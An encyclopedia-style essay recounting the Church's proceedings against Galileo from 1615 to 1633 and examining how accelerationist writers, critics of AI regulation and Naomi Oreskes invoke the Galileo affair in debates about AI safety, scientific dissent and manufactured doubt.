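# The Galileo affair in debates about artificial intelligence

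## The trial of Galileo and the ban on heliocentrism

The Galileo affair usually means the Catholic Church's proceedings over heliocentrism from 1615 to 1633, which ended in the conviction of Galileo Galilei, and the later dispute over their meaning. Nicolaus Copernicus set out heliocentrism, the view that the Earth rotates daily and orbits the Sun yearly, in 1543. Galileo (1564–1642) was an Italian astronomer and physicist and, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Galileo Galilei*, a central figure of the Scientific Revolution.

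Some supporters of effective accelerationism (e/acc), a movement whose members want AI and other technology developed as fast as possible and oppose most restraints on it, compare AI safety advocates to Galileo's judges. AI safety advocates believe advanced AI could do severe harm and want research, rules or delay to prevent it. Historians disagree about how strong Galileo's evidence was and what motivated the judges, but the surviving documents establish most of the order of events.

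### Three models of the heavens

In the model that European scholars inherited from the ancient astronomer Ptolemy, the Earth stands still at the centre, and the Moon, Sun, planets and stars circle it. The planets usually drift one way against the stars, but sometimes they loop backwards. Ptolemy accounted for the loops by placing each planet on a small circle, called an epicycle, whose centre travelled round the Earth on a larger circle. Copernicus put the Sun in the middle and made the Earth a planet. In his model the loops are an effect of perspective, like the apparent backward motion of a slower car as one overtakes it. As Graney points out in *Galileo's Double Star*, this explained why the loops always happen when a planet lines up with the Earth and the Sun, which was a coincidence in Ptolemy's model.

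Copernicus's model had its own problems. If the Earth travels round the Sun, the stars should appear to shift slightly over the year, but nobody had seen this shift, which astronomers call annual parallax. Nor could anyone explain what kept something as heavy as the Earth moving. The Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe avoided both problems with a system in which the planets circle the Sun and the Sun circles a motionless Earth. The relative positions of the Earth, Sun and planets are the same in this Tychonic system as in Copernicus's, so watching the planets could not settle which system was right.

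Galileo began publishing telescopic discoveries in 1610. He saw mountains on the Moon, four moons circling Jupiter, spots on the Sun and, late that year, the phases of Venus. The phases were the strongest evidence against Ptolemy's model, which placed the epicycle of Venus between the Earth and the Sun. Museo Galileo's *Phases of Venus* explains that an observer would then never see more than a thin crescent, because most of the planet's lit side would face away from the Earth. Galileo saw Venus go through a full set of phases like the Moon's, shrinking as it changed from a crescent to a full disc. Venus can look full only on the far side of the Sun, where its greater distance also makes it look smaller. It must therefore circle the Sun. Venus also circles the Sun in Tycho's system, so the University of Oxford's *Galileo's most decisive telescopic observation* describes the phases as devastating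 for Ptolemy but no disproof of Tycho. Galileo took them as support for Copernicus.

### Scripture and the decree of 1616

Galileo's critics also cited the Bible, in which the Sun rises, sets and "hasteth" back to its place. Galileo answered them on 21 December 1613 in a letter to Benedetto Castelli, a Benedictine friar and former pupil who taught mathematics at Pisa, and at greater length in 1615 in the *Letter to the Grand Duchess Christina*. The philosopher Maurice Finocchiaro, in *Retrying Galileo* (2005), distinguishes two replies. The first was that Scripture is an authority on faith and morals but not on natural philosophy, so a contradiction with astronomy would not matter. The second was that the contradiction was doubtful, because the passages, read closely, fit a moving Earth better than a stationary one.

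In 1615 two Dominican friars, Niccolò Lorini and Tommaso Caccini, complained about Galileo's views to the Roman Inquisition, the Church tribunal that tried suspected heresy. Lorini sent a written complaint, and Caccini testified in person that all Florence knew Galileo held and taught that the Sun stands still.

Meanwhile a Carmelite friar, Paolo Antonio Foscarini, had published a defence of heliocentrism as compatible with Scripture, and he sent it to Cardinal Robert Bellarmine, a leading theologian and a member of the Inquisition. Bellarmine replied on 12 April 1615 in the *Letter to Paolo A. Foscarini*, which makes three points:

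- An astronomer could safely speak "suppositionally", assuming that the Earth moves because the assumption fits the observations. To affirm that it really moves was "a very dangerous thing".
- The Council of Trent had forbidden anyone to interpret Scripture against the consensus of the Church Fathers, who all took the passages about the Sun literally. Nor could Foscarini reply that astronomy is not a matter of faith. The Holy Spirit had spoken the words, and on that ground it would be heresy even to deny that Abraham had two sons.
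- If someone truly demonstrated that the Earth circles the Sun, theologians would have to admit that they had misunderstood the passages. Bellarmine doubted that such a demonstration existed and would not believe in one "until it is shown me". A good fit with the observations did not count as one.

Galileo went to Rome to defend his position, and in February 1616 the Inquisition asked its theological consultants for an opinion. On 24 February eleven consultants unanimously called the proposition that the Sun stands still at the centre of the world "foolish and absurd in philosophy" and "formally heretical". They judged the motion of the Earth equally absurd in philosophy and "at least" erroneous in faith. *Galileo Trial: 1616 Documents*, on the teaching site SHiPS, includes their opinion in Finocchiaro's translation.

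The next day Pope Paul V ordered Bellarmine to warn Galileo to abandon the opinion. If Galileo refused, the Inquisition's commissary, Michelangelo Seghizzi, was to command him before a notary and witnesses to abstain completely from teaching, defending or discussing it. If he still refused, he was to go to prison. According to the Inquisition's record of 26 February, Bellarmine gave the warning and Seghizzi "immediately" followed it with a formal injunction forbidding Galileo to "hold, teach, or defend" the opinion "in any way whatever, either orally or in writing". If he disobeyed, the Inquisition would proceed against him. Galileo promised to obey.

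Scholars have disputed that record ever since they could read it. The pope had ordered the injunction only if Galileo refused the warning, but the record contains no sign that he refused, and it lacks his signature. Bellarmine reported to the Inquisition on 3 March that Galileo had accepted the warning and did not mention an injunction. Finocchiaro (2016), in *Galileo's First Confrontation with the Inquisition (1616)*, concludes that the injunction seems illegitimate even if the record is authentic and accurate. The historian Thomas Mayer had defended its legitimacy. The injunction mattered because someone forbidden only to "hold or defend" a theory could still explain it as a hypothesis, which would be much harder under a ban on teaching it "in any way whatever".

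On 5 March, the cardinals in charge of the Index, the Church's list of forbidden books, publicly declared the doctrine of the moving Earth false and "altogether contrary to the Holy Scripture", though they did not call it heretical. They banned Foscarini's book and every other book that taught the doctrine. They suspended Copernicus's *On the Revolutions of the Heavenly Spheres* and Diego de Zúñiga's commentary on Job pending correction. Nobody, "of whatever station or condition", could print, read or own a banned book, and anyone who had one had to surrender it to a bishop or inquisitor, under the penalties set by the Council of Trent and the Index.

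The cardinals did not name any of Galileo's books. Rumours still spread that the Inquisition had made him recant, so he asked Bellarmine for a certificate denying this. Bellarmine wrote one on 26 May, stating that Galileo had not abjured anything or received any penance, and that Bellarmine had only notified him that the doctrine "cannot be defended or held". The certificate does not include the word "teach" or the phrase "in any way whatever".

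In 1620 the same body of cardinals issued corrections to Copernicus's book that turned its statements about the Earth's motion into hypotheses. Catholics could then read the corrected book, though in practice they still applied for permission. Kelly (2026), in *Galileo's Three Repudiations of Copernicanism*, cites the historian Hannah Marcus's count of thirty-two such requests between 1616 and 1632.

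### The *Dialogue* and the trial of 1633

Cardinal Maffeo Barberini, who had helped issue the decree of 1616 and been an ally of Galileo's, became Pope Urban VIII in 1623. Galileo visited him in Rome the next year and then, by his own account, began writing about Copernicus again. The result was the *Dialogue*, a long conversation about the systems of Ptolemy and Copernicus in which Galileo claims not to decide between them.

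Galileo later described the licensing under oath, in testimony that Famous Trials publishes in Finocchiaro's translation as *Galileo's Four Depositions*. In 1630 he took the manuscript to Rome and gave the chief censor, the Dominican Niccolò Riccardi, full authority to add, delete and change. Riccardi had an associate examine it, reviewed it himself and approved it for printing in Rome. Plague then closed the roads, so Riccardi agreed to printing in Florence, where another Dominican, a consultant to the Inquisition, read the text. Riccardi also revised the preface and passed on the pope's wish that the book include the argument that God could produce what we observe in infinitely many ways, so nobody should insist on one. Galileo did not tell Riccardi about the injunction of 1616.

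The book came out in Florence in February 1632. When copies reached Rome that summer, Riccardi judged that Galileo had not followed his directions and, on the pope's command, ordered every copy seized. Officials found the record of the injunction in the files. In a report to the Inquisition, an anonymous writer complained that Galileo had concealed the injunction and that the book often went beyond hypothesis, but acknowledged that corrections could fix such faults. Instead of having the book corrected, Urban summoned Galileo to Rome.

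The commissary, Vincenzo Maculano, first questioned Galileo on 12 April 1633. Galileo produced a copy of Bellarmine's certificate. He said that he did not remember the phrase "in any way whatever" and that he had broken no order, because the *Dialogue* showed Copernicus's arguments to be "invalid and inconclusive". By 21 April the cardinals had decided that the book defended the condemned theory, and they foresaw difficulties at a trial if he kept denying it. Maculano got permission to speak to him privately. Kelly describes what followed as a plea bargain in which Galileo agreed, in return for lenient treatment, to plead guilty to charges the Inquisition had not yet named.

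On 30 April Galileo told the court that he had reread his book and that it seemed almost the work of another author. He said that "vain ambition, pure ignorance, and inadvertence" had led him to make two arguments for the Earth's motion, from sunspots and from the tides, look stronger than they were. He offered to write a continuation that refuted them. On 10 May he handed in a written defence with the original of the certificate.

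On 16 June, Urban decided that the Inquisition would question Galileo about his intention under threat of torture and, if he held firm, make him abjure. At the examination on 21 June, Galileo swore that he had been undecided before 1616 and had since then held Ptolemy's view to be true. His examiners told him to tell the truth or be tortured. He replied, "I am here to obey," and repeated his denial, and they let him go without torturing him.

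The cardinals pronounced sentence the next day, 22 June 1633, at the convent of Santa Maria sopra Minerva. They said the certificate made matters worse, since Galileo had defended a doctrine he knew to be contrary to Scripture, and they treated the printing licence as void because he had hidden the injunction to get it. They convicted him of suspected heresy rather than disobedience. Museo Galileo's *Sentence of condemnation of Galileo* quotes their finding that he was "vehemently suspected of heresy", which fell short of formal heresy. He had given cause to think he believed that the Sun is the unmoving centre of the world and that one may defend an opinion as probable after the Church has declared it contrary to Scripture. They banned the *Dialogue*, sentenced him to prison and ordered him to recite penitential psalms every week.

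Galileo then knelt and read out an abjuration. He swore that he had always believed what the Church taught, renounced his "errors and heresies", vowed never again to say or write anything that might raise similar suspicion about him, and promised to report any heretic he came across. Kelly explains that canon law would have treated a second conviction as a relapse into heresy, punishable by burning at the stake. The story that he muttered "And yet it moves" is a legend.

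The Inquisition gave the case unusual publicity by sending copies of the sentence to papal ambassadors and inquisitors around Europe, as *The Inquisition's Semicolon* (2014) recounts. The *Dialogue* went on the list of banned books in August 1634, and the cardinals denied even scholars permission to read it.

Galileo spent one night in the Inquisition's prison. He stayed briefly at the Villa Medici in Rome and then for some months with the archbishop of Siena, an admirer, before the authorities let him return to his villa at Arcetri, outside Florence. He remained under house arrest for the rest of his life. When he kept asking to visit Florence, the Inquisition threatened him with prison. In 1638 Urban let Castelli visit him, but Castelli would be automatically excommunicated if the two men discussed the Earth's motion. That year Galileo, by then going blind, published his last major work,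 on the strength of materials and the motion of bodies. He died on 8 January 1642.

### The slow reversal

The ban outlasted Galileo by nearly two centuries. In 1758 the Church dropped the general prohibition on heliocentric books from its new Index, but Palumbo notes in *…that the Earth moves and the Sun stands still* that the individual bans on Copernicus, Zúñiga, Foscarini, Johannes Kepler and Galileo stayed in place. The inconsistency caused little trouble until 1819, when the chief censor in Rome, Filippo Anfossi, cited the decree of 1616 and refused to license an astronomy textbook by Giuseppe Settele, a professor at the city's university.

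Settele appealed to Pope Pius VII with the help of the Inquisition's commissary, Maurizio Olivieri. Olivieri conceded that astronomers still did not agree that anyone had measured annual parallax, but for about a century they had known of the aberration of starlight, a small yearly shift in the stars' apparent positions caused by the Earth's motion. He called it a physical demonstration that the Earth moves. On 16 August 1820 the pope decided in Settele's favor. The *Decree of Approval for the Work "Elements of Astronomy"* permits Catholics to affirm the Earth's motion as astronomers then understood it and asks Settele to add notes explaining that later observations had removed the old difficulties. In 1822 the Inquisition confirmed that Catholics could accept the Earth's motion as fact. The Index of 1835 was the first to omit the banned heliocentric books, and it did so without comment.

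Pope John Paul II called for a new study of the case in 1979 and set up a commission in 1981. He presented its conclusions on 31 October 1992 in *On the Galileo Affair*, a speech to the Pontifical Academy of Sciences. He said that most theologians of Galileo's day had failed to distinguish Scripture from its interpretation, and so had treated a scientific question as one of doctrine, and that Galileo had understood this better than they did. The pope also faulted Galileo for refusing to present heliocentrism as a hypothesis while he lacked conclusive proof, and he called the episode a "tragic mutual incomprehension". He neither apologised to Galileo nor pardoned him in the speech, although Astronomy's *Oct. 31, 1992* (2025) recalls that newspapers announced that the Church had done one or the other.

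## The case that those who would restrain AI repeat the Inquisition's error

People cited Galileo in arguments about thinking machines before the phrase "artificial intelligence" existed. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) proposed the test now named after him, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. In a long section of the paper, he answered people who thought that no machine could ever think.

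### Turing and the theological objection

Turing took the religious objection first. It holds that thinking is a function of the immortal soul and that God has given souls to human beings but not to animals or machines, so no machine can think. Turing rejected every part of this but first answered it in theological terms. The objection seemed to him to limit God's omnipotence, since God could give a soul to an elephant if its brain were good enough, and likewise to a machine. He argued that building such a machine would no more usurp God's power than having children does.

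Turing then set that reply aside as speculation and said that theological arguments had a poor record. In Galileo's time, people had argued that the verse in Joshua where the Sun stands still and a psalm saying God made the Earth never to move were enough to refute Copernicus. "With our present knowledge such an argument appears futile," Turing wrote, but it had made "a quite different impression" before anyone had that knowledge.

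In the paper, Turing used the parallel only against arguments that decide from religious doctrine what can exist in nature. It is not evidence that machines can think, because a claim can be false even when its opponents argue badly. He did not mention the trial or accuse anyone of suppressing research, and his last remark is a concession to Galileo's critics.

Turing came closer to the modern use of the Galileo affair in a 1951 talk. He predicted that building intelligent machines would meet "great opposition" unless religious toleration had advanced greatly since Galileo's day. But he was also uneasy about the machines, and in a BBC broadcast the same year he described the threat from them as "remote but not astronomically remote".

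Accelerationists might find more to like in Turing's answer to what he called the "Heads in the Sand" objection. It says that thinking machines would have dreadful consequences, so we should hope and believe they are impossible. Turing thought people who felt this way needed consolation more than refutation. But today's AI safety advocates worry because they expect machines to become very capable.

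Gonçalves (2024), in *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment*, compares the test to Galileo's argument about falling bodies. If heavy stones fell faster than light ones, a light stone tied to a heavy one should slow it down, yet the pair should also fall faster than either stone because it weighs more. Galileo could not produce the vacuum he needed to check his own view. Robert Boyle later built air pumps to study falling bodies in evacuated chambers, and in 1971 an astronaut dropped a hammer and a feather on the Moon. Turing likewise proposed his test before anyone could build the machine it involved.

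Gonçalves thinks both thought experiments mattered as propaganda, in the old neutral sense of spreading an idea to the next generation. Jack Copeland's introduction to the 1950 paper quotes Turing's friend Robin Gandy, who also called the paper propaganda. Gonçalves also compares Turing to Copernicus, saying that Turing wanted to detach the meaning of "thinking" from the human species, much as people had once detached the meaning of "universe" from the Earth. These points concern how scientists change minds, and they don't support the charge that AI's critics behave like inquisitors.

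### Accelerationists and the enemies of progress

*The Enemies of Progress*, an essay in Brian Chau's newsletter From the New World, comes closest to making that charge openly. Chau is a former mathematician and machine learning engineer. The newsletter directory Sidestack lists the newsletter's author as executive director of Alliance for the Future, a Washington nonprofit that lobbies against AI regulation, and Transformer's *Alliance for the Future director Brian Chau* names him as its founder and director. He has since left the post. The essay probably dates from about 2024, since Chau counts fifty years from a 1974 law.

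Chau was wary of direct association with e/acc, but Transformer describes the alliance as "closely linked" to the movement and reports that e/acc's founder, Guillaume Verdon, was on the alliance's board.

Chau argues that progress has enemies, and that society would be healthier and more advanced today without them. His list of them begins with the "zealots who arrested and censored Galileo", followed by the protesters against nuclear energy and the people who kept life-saving drugs from patients for the sake of "bureaucratic compliance". He writes that anyone who believes progress is a fundamental moral good must believe that some people are "a fundamental moral evil". Elsewhere in the essay, he describes those who would slow or stop AI research as "a dangerous fringe" and predicts that the resulting stagnation would kill hundreds of thousands of Americans, if not millions.

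Chau implies, but never quite says, that AI safety advocates are the new Inquisition. He warns that "history repeats itself" and attacks "well-funded activists with a pseudo-religious fervor" who would destroy a young science over hypothetical doomsday scenarios. This seems to be about AI until he says he means the anti-nuclear movement of the 1970s. The intended parallel is hard to miss, because he calls the movement's members "nuclear Doomers", and "doomer" is what accelerationists call AI safety advocates.

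The essay is careless about history. Chau writes that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission "unilaterally banned" new plants for fifty years, but in 2012 the commission licensed two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, and both now run. His specific complaints about AI concern energy permits, copyright and discrimination law, and have little to do with AI safety advocates. Only discrimination law resembles censorship, because Chau thinks it stops AI systems from making "factually correct statistical observations".

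The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, a much more prominent ally of the movement, has made a similar complaint without mentioning Galileo. Gordon (2023), in *‘Don’t let the thought police suppress A.I.,’ argues Marc Andreessen*, reports on the nearly 7,000-word essay that Andreessen published that June. Andreessen used "thought police," a term from George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, for the "small and isolated coterie of partisan social engineers" who, he said, wanted to decide what AI systems may say, for instance by keeping them from producing hate speech or misinformation. He conceded that any platform must restrict some speech, such as incitement to violence, but expected even modest limits to lead to demands for more. Gordon notes that Andreessen gave no specific example of AI censorship that had gone too far.

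Explicit comparisons with Galileo's judges seem to be uncommon among accelerationists, and Chau is the only writer with clear ties to e/acc who plainly makes one. The manifesto of his own organisation, Alliance for the Future, instead compares people who want to stop machine learning to those who once wanted to stop electricity, cars, aeroplanes, vaccines and computers. Andreessen's favourite precedent is nuclear power. Techdirt's *New Year's Message* (2023) quotes his claim that the Precautionary Principle, the rule that a technology should be held back until its safety is clear, was invented to prevent civilian nuclear power and "would have prevented virtually all progress" since fire. Techdirt's writer agreed that people had been too cautious about nuclear power but thought Andreessen had the cause backwards.

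According to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, the founders of e/acc believe that a monoculture has captured the technology world and that fear of the future could paralyse it. This belief casts them as dissenters, so it is easy to see why Galileo would appeal to the movement.

### Rome and a "second Galileo"

In 2026 the Church itself addressed AI in an encyclical, a formal letter of papal teaching. Pope Leo XIV signed it on 15 May and the Vatican released it on 25 May, according to the Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026). The signing fell on the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's letter on workers and capital.

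In the subtitle of *Where the Pope is right about AI*, David Orban warns that Rome "risks a second Galileo". Orban has argued for AI rights and human enhancement for years, yet he agrees with much of the encyclical. Like Leo, he is alarmed by AI monopolies and concentrated wealth, and he refuses to measure people by their output. He also wants to protect people who choose not to enhance themselves.

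They part over two questions. One is whether a machine could ever be a person. Leo writes that AI systems "merely imitate" intelligence, that they feel neither joy nor pain and that they have no moral conscience, whereas Orban expects AI persons to be a new kind of person. The other is transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome their biological limits. Leo rejects it by name and insists that "humanity must never be replaced or surpassed". Orban's remark about Galileo belongs to this second dispute. It took the Church "500 years" to see its error over Galileo, he writes, and he hopes that it will need less time to see its error in condemning transhumanism. (The figure is too high: the Inquisition accepted the Earth's motion in 1822, 189 years after the trial, and John Paul II gave his speech 359 years after it.)

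The comparison fits this dispute poorly. Heliocentrism was a claim about how the planets move, and better instruments eventually confirmed it, but whether humanity ought to surpass itself is a question of value that observation cannot settle. Orban has a better case on personhood, because Leo makes claims about what machines are and can never be. He could turn out to be wrong about them, as the consultants of 1616 were about the Sun.

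The means differ too. In *How I Learned to Fear AI*, the English professor John Plotz (2026) writes that his first reaction to news of the encyclical was dread: "Forgive me for flashing back to Galileo". He felt guiltier about this "knee-jerk anti-popery" the more carefully he read. He found a critique of private technological power and a call for "adequate regulatory tools". He also points out that the letter does not claim to be infallible and that Leo made his case with "words and words alone". The cardinals of 1616 banned books and threatened anyone who kept them. Leo asks governments to regulate, which could lead to coercion, but the decision would be theirs.

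### The argument at full strength

Chau's and Andreessen's writing contains insults, but also an argument that deserves a careful statement. People in authority tend to forbid what frightens them, when the harm they fear is still a forecast and may never come. The harm done by forbidding is harder to see, because it consists of discoveries nobody makes and deaths those discoveries would have prevented.

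Chau calls the deaths caused by delaying medicines an "invisible graveyard". If a regulator approves a drug that kills a thousand people, their families know whom to blame, but the families of a thousand people who die because a drug was delayed never find out that it would have saved them. A regulator who wants to avoid blame will therefore delay too often. Andreessen applies the same reasoning to AI. Programmable Mutter's *The Singularity is Nigh!*, which reprints an article from The Economist, quotes his view that slowing AI "will cost human lives" and amounts to "murder".

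Unlike the drug example, the Galileo affair involved a prohibition that obstructed the work that might have proved it wrong. Bellarmine was willing to reinterpret Scripture if someone showed him a demonstration that the Earth moves. Within a year the Church had banned every book that taught the doctrine, which made it much harder for Catholics to work towards such a demonstration in public. Someone who opposes restraint can make the same objection to any demand that developers prove an AI system safe before they build it, because much of the proof would have to come from building and studying such systems.

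The argument is weak where it claims that only the feared harm is speculative. Chau's figure for the deaths that slower AI would cause is also a forecast, and he offers no calculation for it. The comparison with 1616 is also weak, because theologians then overruled astronomers on astronomy, whereas some of the people who warn about advanced AI are experts in the field. They may be mistaken, but they include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work on the neural networks behind it.

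### Asserting a claim and building a system

Galileo's judges punished him for what he had asserted. AI rules mostly govern conduct, such as training a large model or releasing it to the public. Anyone may still write that advanced AI is harmless or that the rules are foolish. The equivalent of the 1616 decree would be a law against publishing those opinions.

Opponents of regulation often describe the rules as though they were such a law. In 2024 Alliance for the Future campaigned against SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of large AI models, warning that it could "throw model developers in jail for the thoughtcrime of doing AI research". Transformer lists this among the campaign's false claims.

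However, the alliance's manifesto contains part of a serious reply. On this view, AI is less like oil or shovels than like "mathematical equations, programming languages, or speech", and licensing it would be like licensing statistics. If that is right, a rule about building models also regulates expression.

The reply is more persuasive when it rests on how scientists learn. Galileo's case against Ptolemy depended on the phases of Venus, which he could not have seen without a telescope. Boyle needed his air pumps to study how things fall without air. If the Church had allowed discussion of heliocentrism but outlawed telescopes, it would have damaged astronomy more than it did by banning books. Similarly, AI researchers often cannot tell what a new model will be able to do until someone trains it. A ban on training can therefore leave a question unanswered indefinitely, even if everyone remains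 free to argue about it.

This argument applies more strongly to some restrictions than to others. A rule that delays the public release of a finished model leaves its developer free to study it in the meantime, so little knowledge is lost, though outside researchers lose more. A ban on training models above a certain size would hold back knowledge much more. The manifesto treats a method that an engineer could write in a night and a model that costs billions as the same thing, but a law can easily restrict the model without restricting the method.

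Nobody would have come to physical harm if Galileo's claim about the Earth had been wrong, but if AI safety advocates are right, building a sufficiently capable system could injure people who never agreed to the risk. The alliance wants the law to punish harmful acts and leave the technology alone, as it does when someone commits fraud by email. That works when there is a culprit and the damage is small enough that punishing them afterwards is enough. AI safety advocates fear cases where neither condition holds.

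This objection is weaker against Andreessen's complaint than against Chau's, because Andreessen's concerns what AI systems may say. If a government ordered developers to make their models deny a well-supported finding, that would closely resemble what happened in 1616. But Gordon's report describes restrictions that companies chose for their own products, such as OpenAI's blocks on hateful or violent answers from ChatGPT.

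### Who can punish

The Inquisition could imprison Galileo, threaten him with torture and, if he relapsed, hand him over to be burned. Most of AI's critics are researchers, campaigners and writers, who can do none of this. Their opponents have considerable resources. Fortune (2025) reported that a new pro-AI political fund, Leading the Future, would help to counter Hinton and Bengio's case for regulation. The fund has raised $125 million, according to Zershaaneh Qureshi. Qureshi also reports that after Encode, an advocacy group, filed a court brief against OpenAI's plan to restructure as a for-profit company, OpenAI subpoenaed Encode's Nathan Calvin, and a sheriff's deputy delivered the papers to his home.

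Some critics also turn the religious charge against accelerationists. Mike Brock, a former technology executive, argues in Techdirt's *Effective Accelerationism Is Just Technological Authoritarianism With A Smile* that the movement treats scepticism as "dangerous heresy". The Economist's writer called Andreessen's later *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* a "Nicene creed for the cult of progress" and counted 113 uses of "we believe" in it. These remarks are fair as mockery, but accelerationists have no more power than AI safety advocates to jail the people they call heretics. Industry's claim to be persecuted, which Naomi Oreskes has studied in older disputes, is a separate matter from calling others heretics.

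Accelerationists can answer that critics do not need coercive power if they can persuade those who have it. Lorini and Caccini, the friars who complained about Galileo in 1615, could not have banned books themselves. The alliance's manifesto makes this kind of argument, describing advocates of strict AI rules as backed by billions of dollars and connected in Washington, London and Brussels.

Events in 2026 strengthened the answer. On 12 June the US Commerce Department used export controls to make the AI company Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the government now licenses frontier models in practice, although the president's executive order that month disclaimed any licensing requirement. 404 Media's headline *Big Tech Backed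 Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead* suggests that the change surprised many in the industry. "Decel" is accelerationist slang for someone who wants to slow technology down.

The order shows that a government can take an AI model away from its users almost overnight. It is weaker evidence that AI safety advocates have that power, because the Commerce Department made the decision. The order also lasted nineteen days and affected access to two products, whereas the Inquisition confined Galileo for the rest of his life and forbade him to defend an idea.

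Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in Congress in September 2026. The bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), published in Reason magazine, argues that the ban would cover systems already in use. The bill has not become law. If it did, researchers could still publish any argument about superintelligence, but building a superintelligent system to test the argument would be a crime.

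## Oreskes's case that powerful industries pose as Galileo

Naomi Oreskes, a historian of science at Harvard University, has spent years studying people who disputed the evidence that tobacco, pesticides and fossil fuels do harm. She thinks such people pose as Galileo while helping the powerful.

Oreskes made this case in March 2025 on *Weaponizing Uncertainty*, an episode of the podcast Your Undivided Attention. The podcast is produced by the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that campaigns about the harms of social media and AI. One of the two hosts mentioned Galileo and the Pope as an early case of someone in power suppressing a scientific claim because of what it might undermine. Oreskes replied that the physicists who had disputed the science on tobacco and climate liked to present themselves as Galileo, as martyrs for the truth, although they were on the side of very powerful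 corporations. Her remark was about those physicists, not AI, which came up later in the conversation.

Oreskes gave no example of the physicists invoking Galileo, but others in the climate dispute have. In a 2011 Republican presidential debate, Governor Rick Perry of Texas defended his doubts about climate science by saying "Galileo got outvoted for a spell". An Australian group that formed the same year to fight a carbon tax called itself the Galileo Movement.

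### Doubt as a strategy

The physicists were Frederick Seitz, Robert Jastrow, William Nierenberg and Fred Singer, who had risen to prominence during the Cold War. Seitz had been president of the US National Academy of Sciences. Oreskes (2015), in *From nuclear winter to climate change*, recounts how Seitz, Jastrow and Nierenberg founded a think tank, the George C. Marshall Institute, in 1984 to defend President Reagan's missile defence plan, which most American scientists opposed. They insisted that the question was still open and that journalists therefore owed them equal time. The tactic worked so well that they used it again on nuclear winter and, as the Cold War ended, on climate change.

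Oreskes does not think they did it for money. On the podcast she said they wrote little in their private papers about whether smoking causes cancer and a great deal about freedom. They feared that a government able to restrict smoking would go on to control where people lived and worked, and that environmental rules were a back door to communism. People who believe this may sincerely feel like dissidents, even while helping a rich industry.

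Manufactured doubt is uncertainty that someone deliberately exaggerates, often with industry money, to delay regulation. *Merchants of Doubt* (Oreskes and Conway, 2010) describes how industry representatives and other sceptics doubted that chemicals were depleting the ozone layer, called the loss inconsequential, or blamed volcanoes. The tobacco industry had understood, according to the book, that "you could use science against itself" (quoted in *Fire & Water*, Pomona College Magazine, 2019). A company that says smoking is safe has to defend that claim against the evidence. If it says only that the science is unsettled, its opponents have to admit that some uncertainty remains, as it always does. They also can't easily refuse a public debate, but agreeing to one helps create the impression that scientists are divided.

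Real scientists also raise doubts, so Oreskes needs a way to distinguish their doubts from industry's. She writes that reopening a debate is always legitimate if there are new data. Her example of an illegitimate reopening is the campaign, begun in the 1990s, to blame the biologist Rachel Carson for millions of malaria deaths because her book *Silent Spring* helped bring about the US ban on the pesticide DDT. The campaigners had no new data, and their story was wrong on a basic point, because the ban applied only in the United States and American manufacturers could still sell DDT abroad for disease control.

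Oreskes also considers people's expertise and where they make their arguments. The four physicists were not climate scientists, and they raised their questions in the *Wall Street Journal*, *Fortune* and *Forbes* instead of at conferences or in scientific journals. These are useful warning signs, but they don't settle who is right, because a physicist writing in *Forbes* can be right about the climate, and Oreskes writes newspaper articles herself.

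### Trusting a community instead of a genius

Oreskes set out the wider theory in her 2019 book *Why Trust Science?*. Historians and philosophers have failed to find one scientific method that guarantees true results, so she needs another reason to believe scientists. She gives two in *Why Should We Trust Science?*, an excerpt from the book. First, scientists study the world for a living, and we rely on them as we rely on plumbers, because they have training we lack. Second, they criticise one another. A researcher presents a finding to colleagues and answers their questions, then submits it to a journal and answers more. After publication, other researchers find out whether they can build on it.

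Individual scientists cannot simply switch off their biases. In Rosenberg's *Why Trust Science?*, an interview for the magazine Salon, Oreskes draws on the feminist philosophers Sandra Harding and Helen Longino, who treat objectivity as something a group achieves. If a group's members have different backgrounds and values, one of them is more likely to notice an assumption the others share. Oreskes cites feminist biologists who pointed out that sexist theories of human origins had left out evidence, and many of their colleagues conceded the point.

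Diversity of funding matters for the same reason. In *Naomi Oreskes, Why trust science?*, Kuykendall (2022) imagines a case where every expert on second-hand smoke agrees that it does not cause cancer and the evidence looks good, but all the experts work for tobacco companies. We would still want to hear from someone the companies did not pay.

This fits poorly with the popular picture of Galileo as a lone genius who sees the truth while everyone else resists it. A discoverer may be right from the start, but other people have no good reason to believe the claim until critics have looked hard for mistakes.

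In this theory, consensus is the judgement a community settles on after such criticism, and Oreskes has tried to measure it. For *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change*, she searched a journal database for the phrase "global climate change" and sorted 928 abstracts from 1993 to 2003 by what they said or assumed. About a fifth explicitly endorsed the view that humans are changing the climate, and none presented evidence against it. Many of the others took no position, and she acknowledges that dissenting papers probably exist among the thousands she did not sample. The result is still hard to reconcile with the idea that climate scientists were deeply divided.

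### When the experts were wrong

Experts have sometimes been badly wrong, and people who reject climate science like to say so. Oreskes examines five of their examples:

- In the nineteenth century the physician Edward Clarke argued that higher education would damage women's health, because the body has only a limited supply of energy. His evidence came from seven women.
- American geologists rejected continental drift, the theory that the continents move, for decades before accepting it.
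- Many scientists supported eugenics, the attempt to improve the human population by controlling who has children.
- Doctors were slow to accept that hormonal contraception could cause depression.
- News reports announced that flossing does nothing for the teeth, because no rigorous trials had shown a benefit. Researchers cannot run a double-blind trial of flossing, since people know whether they are doing it.

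She concludes that scientists had not reached a consensus in any of these cases. In the 1920s, for example, they argued about eugenics in *Science* and *Nature*. Socialist biologists such as J. B. S. Haldane pointed out the class prejudice in eugenic programmes, which Oreskes takes as evidence that political diversity helps a scientific community find its errors. She made the same point about the lack of consensus on continental drift in the Future of Life Institute's *Not Cool Ep 26*, a 2019 interview about climate change. A student of the seismologist Beno Gutenberg in the 1920s wrote down 21 hypotheses about why continents move.

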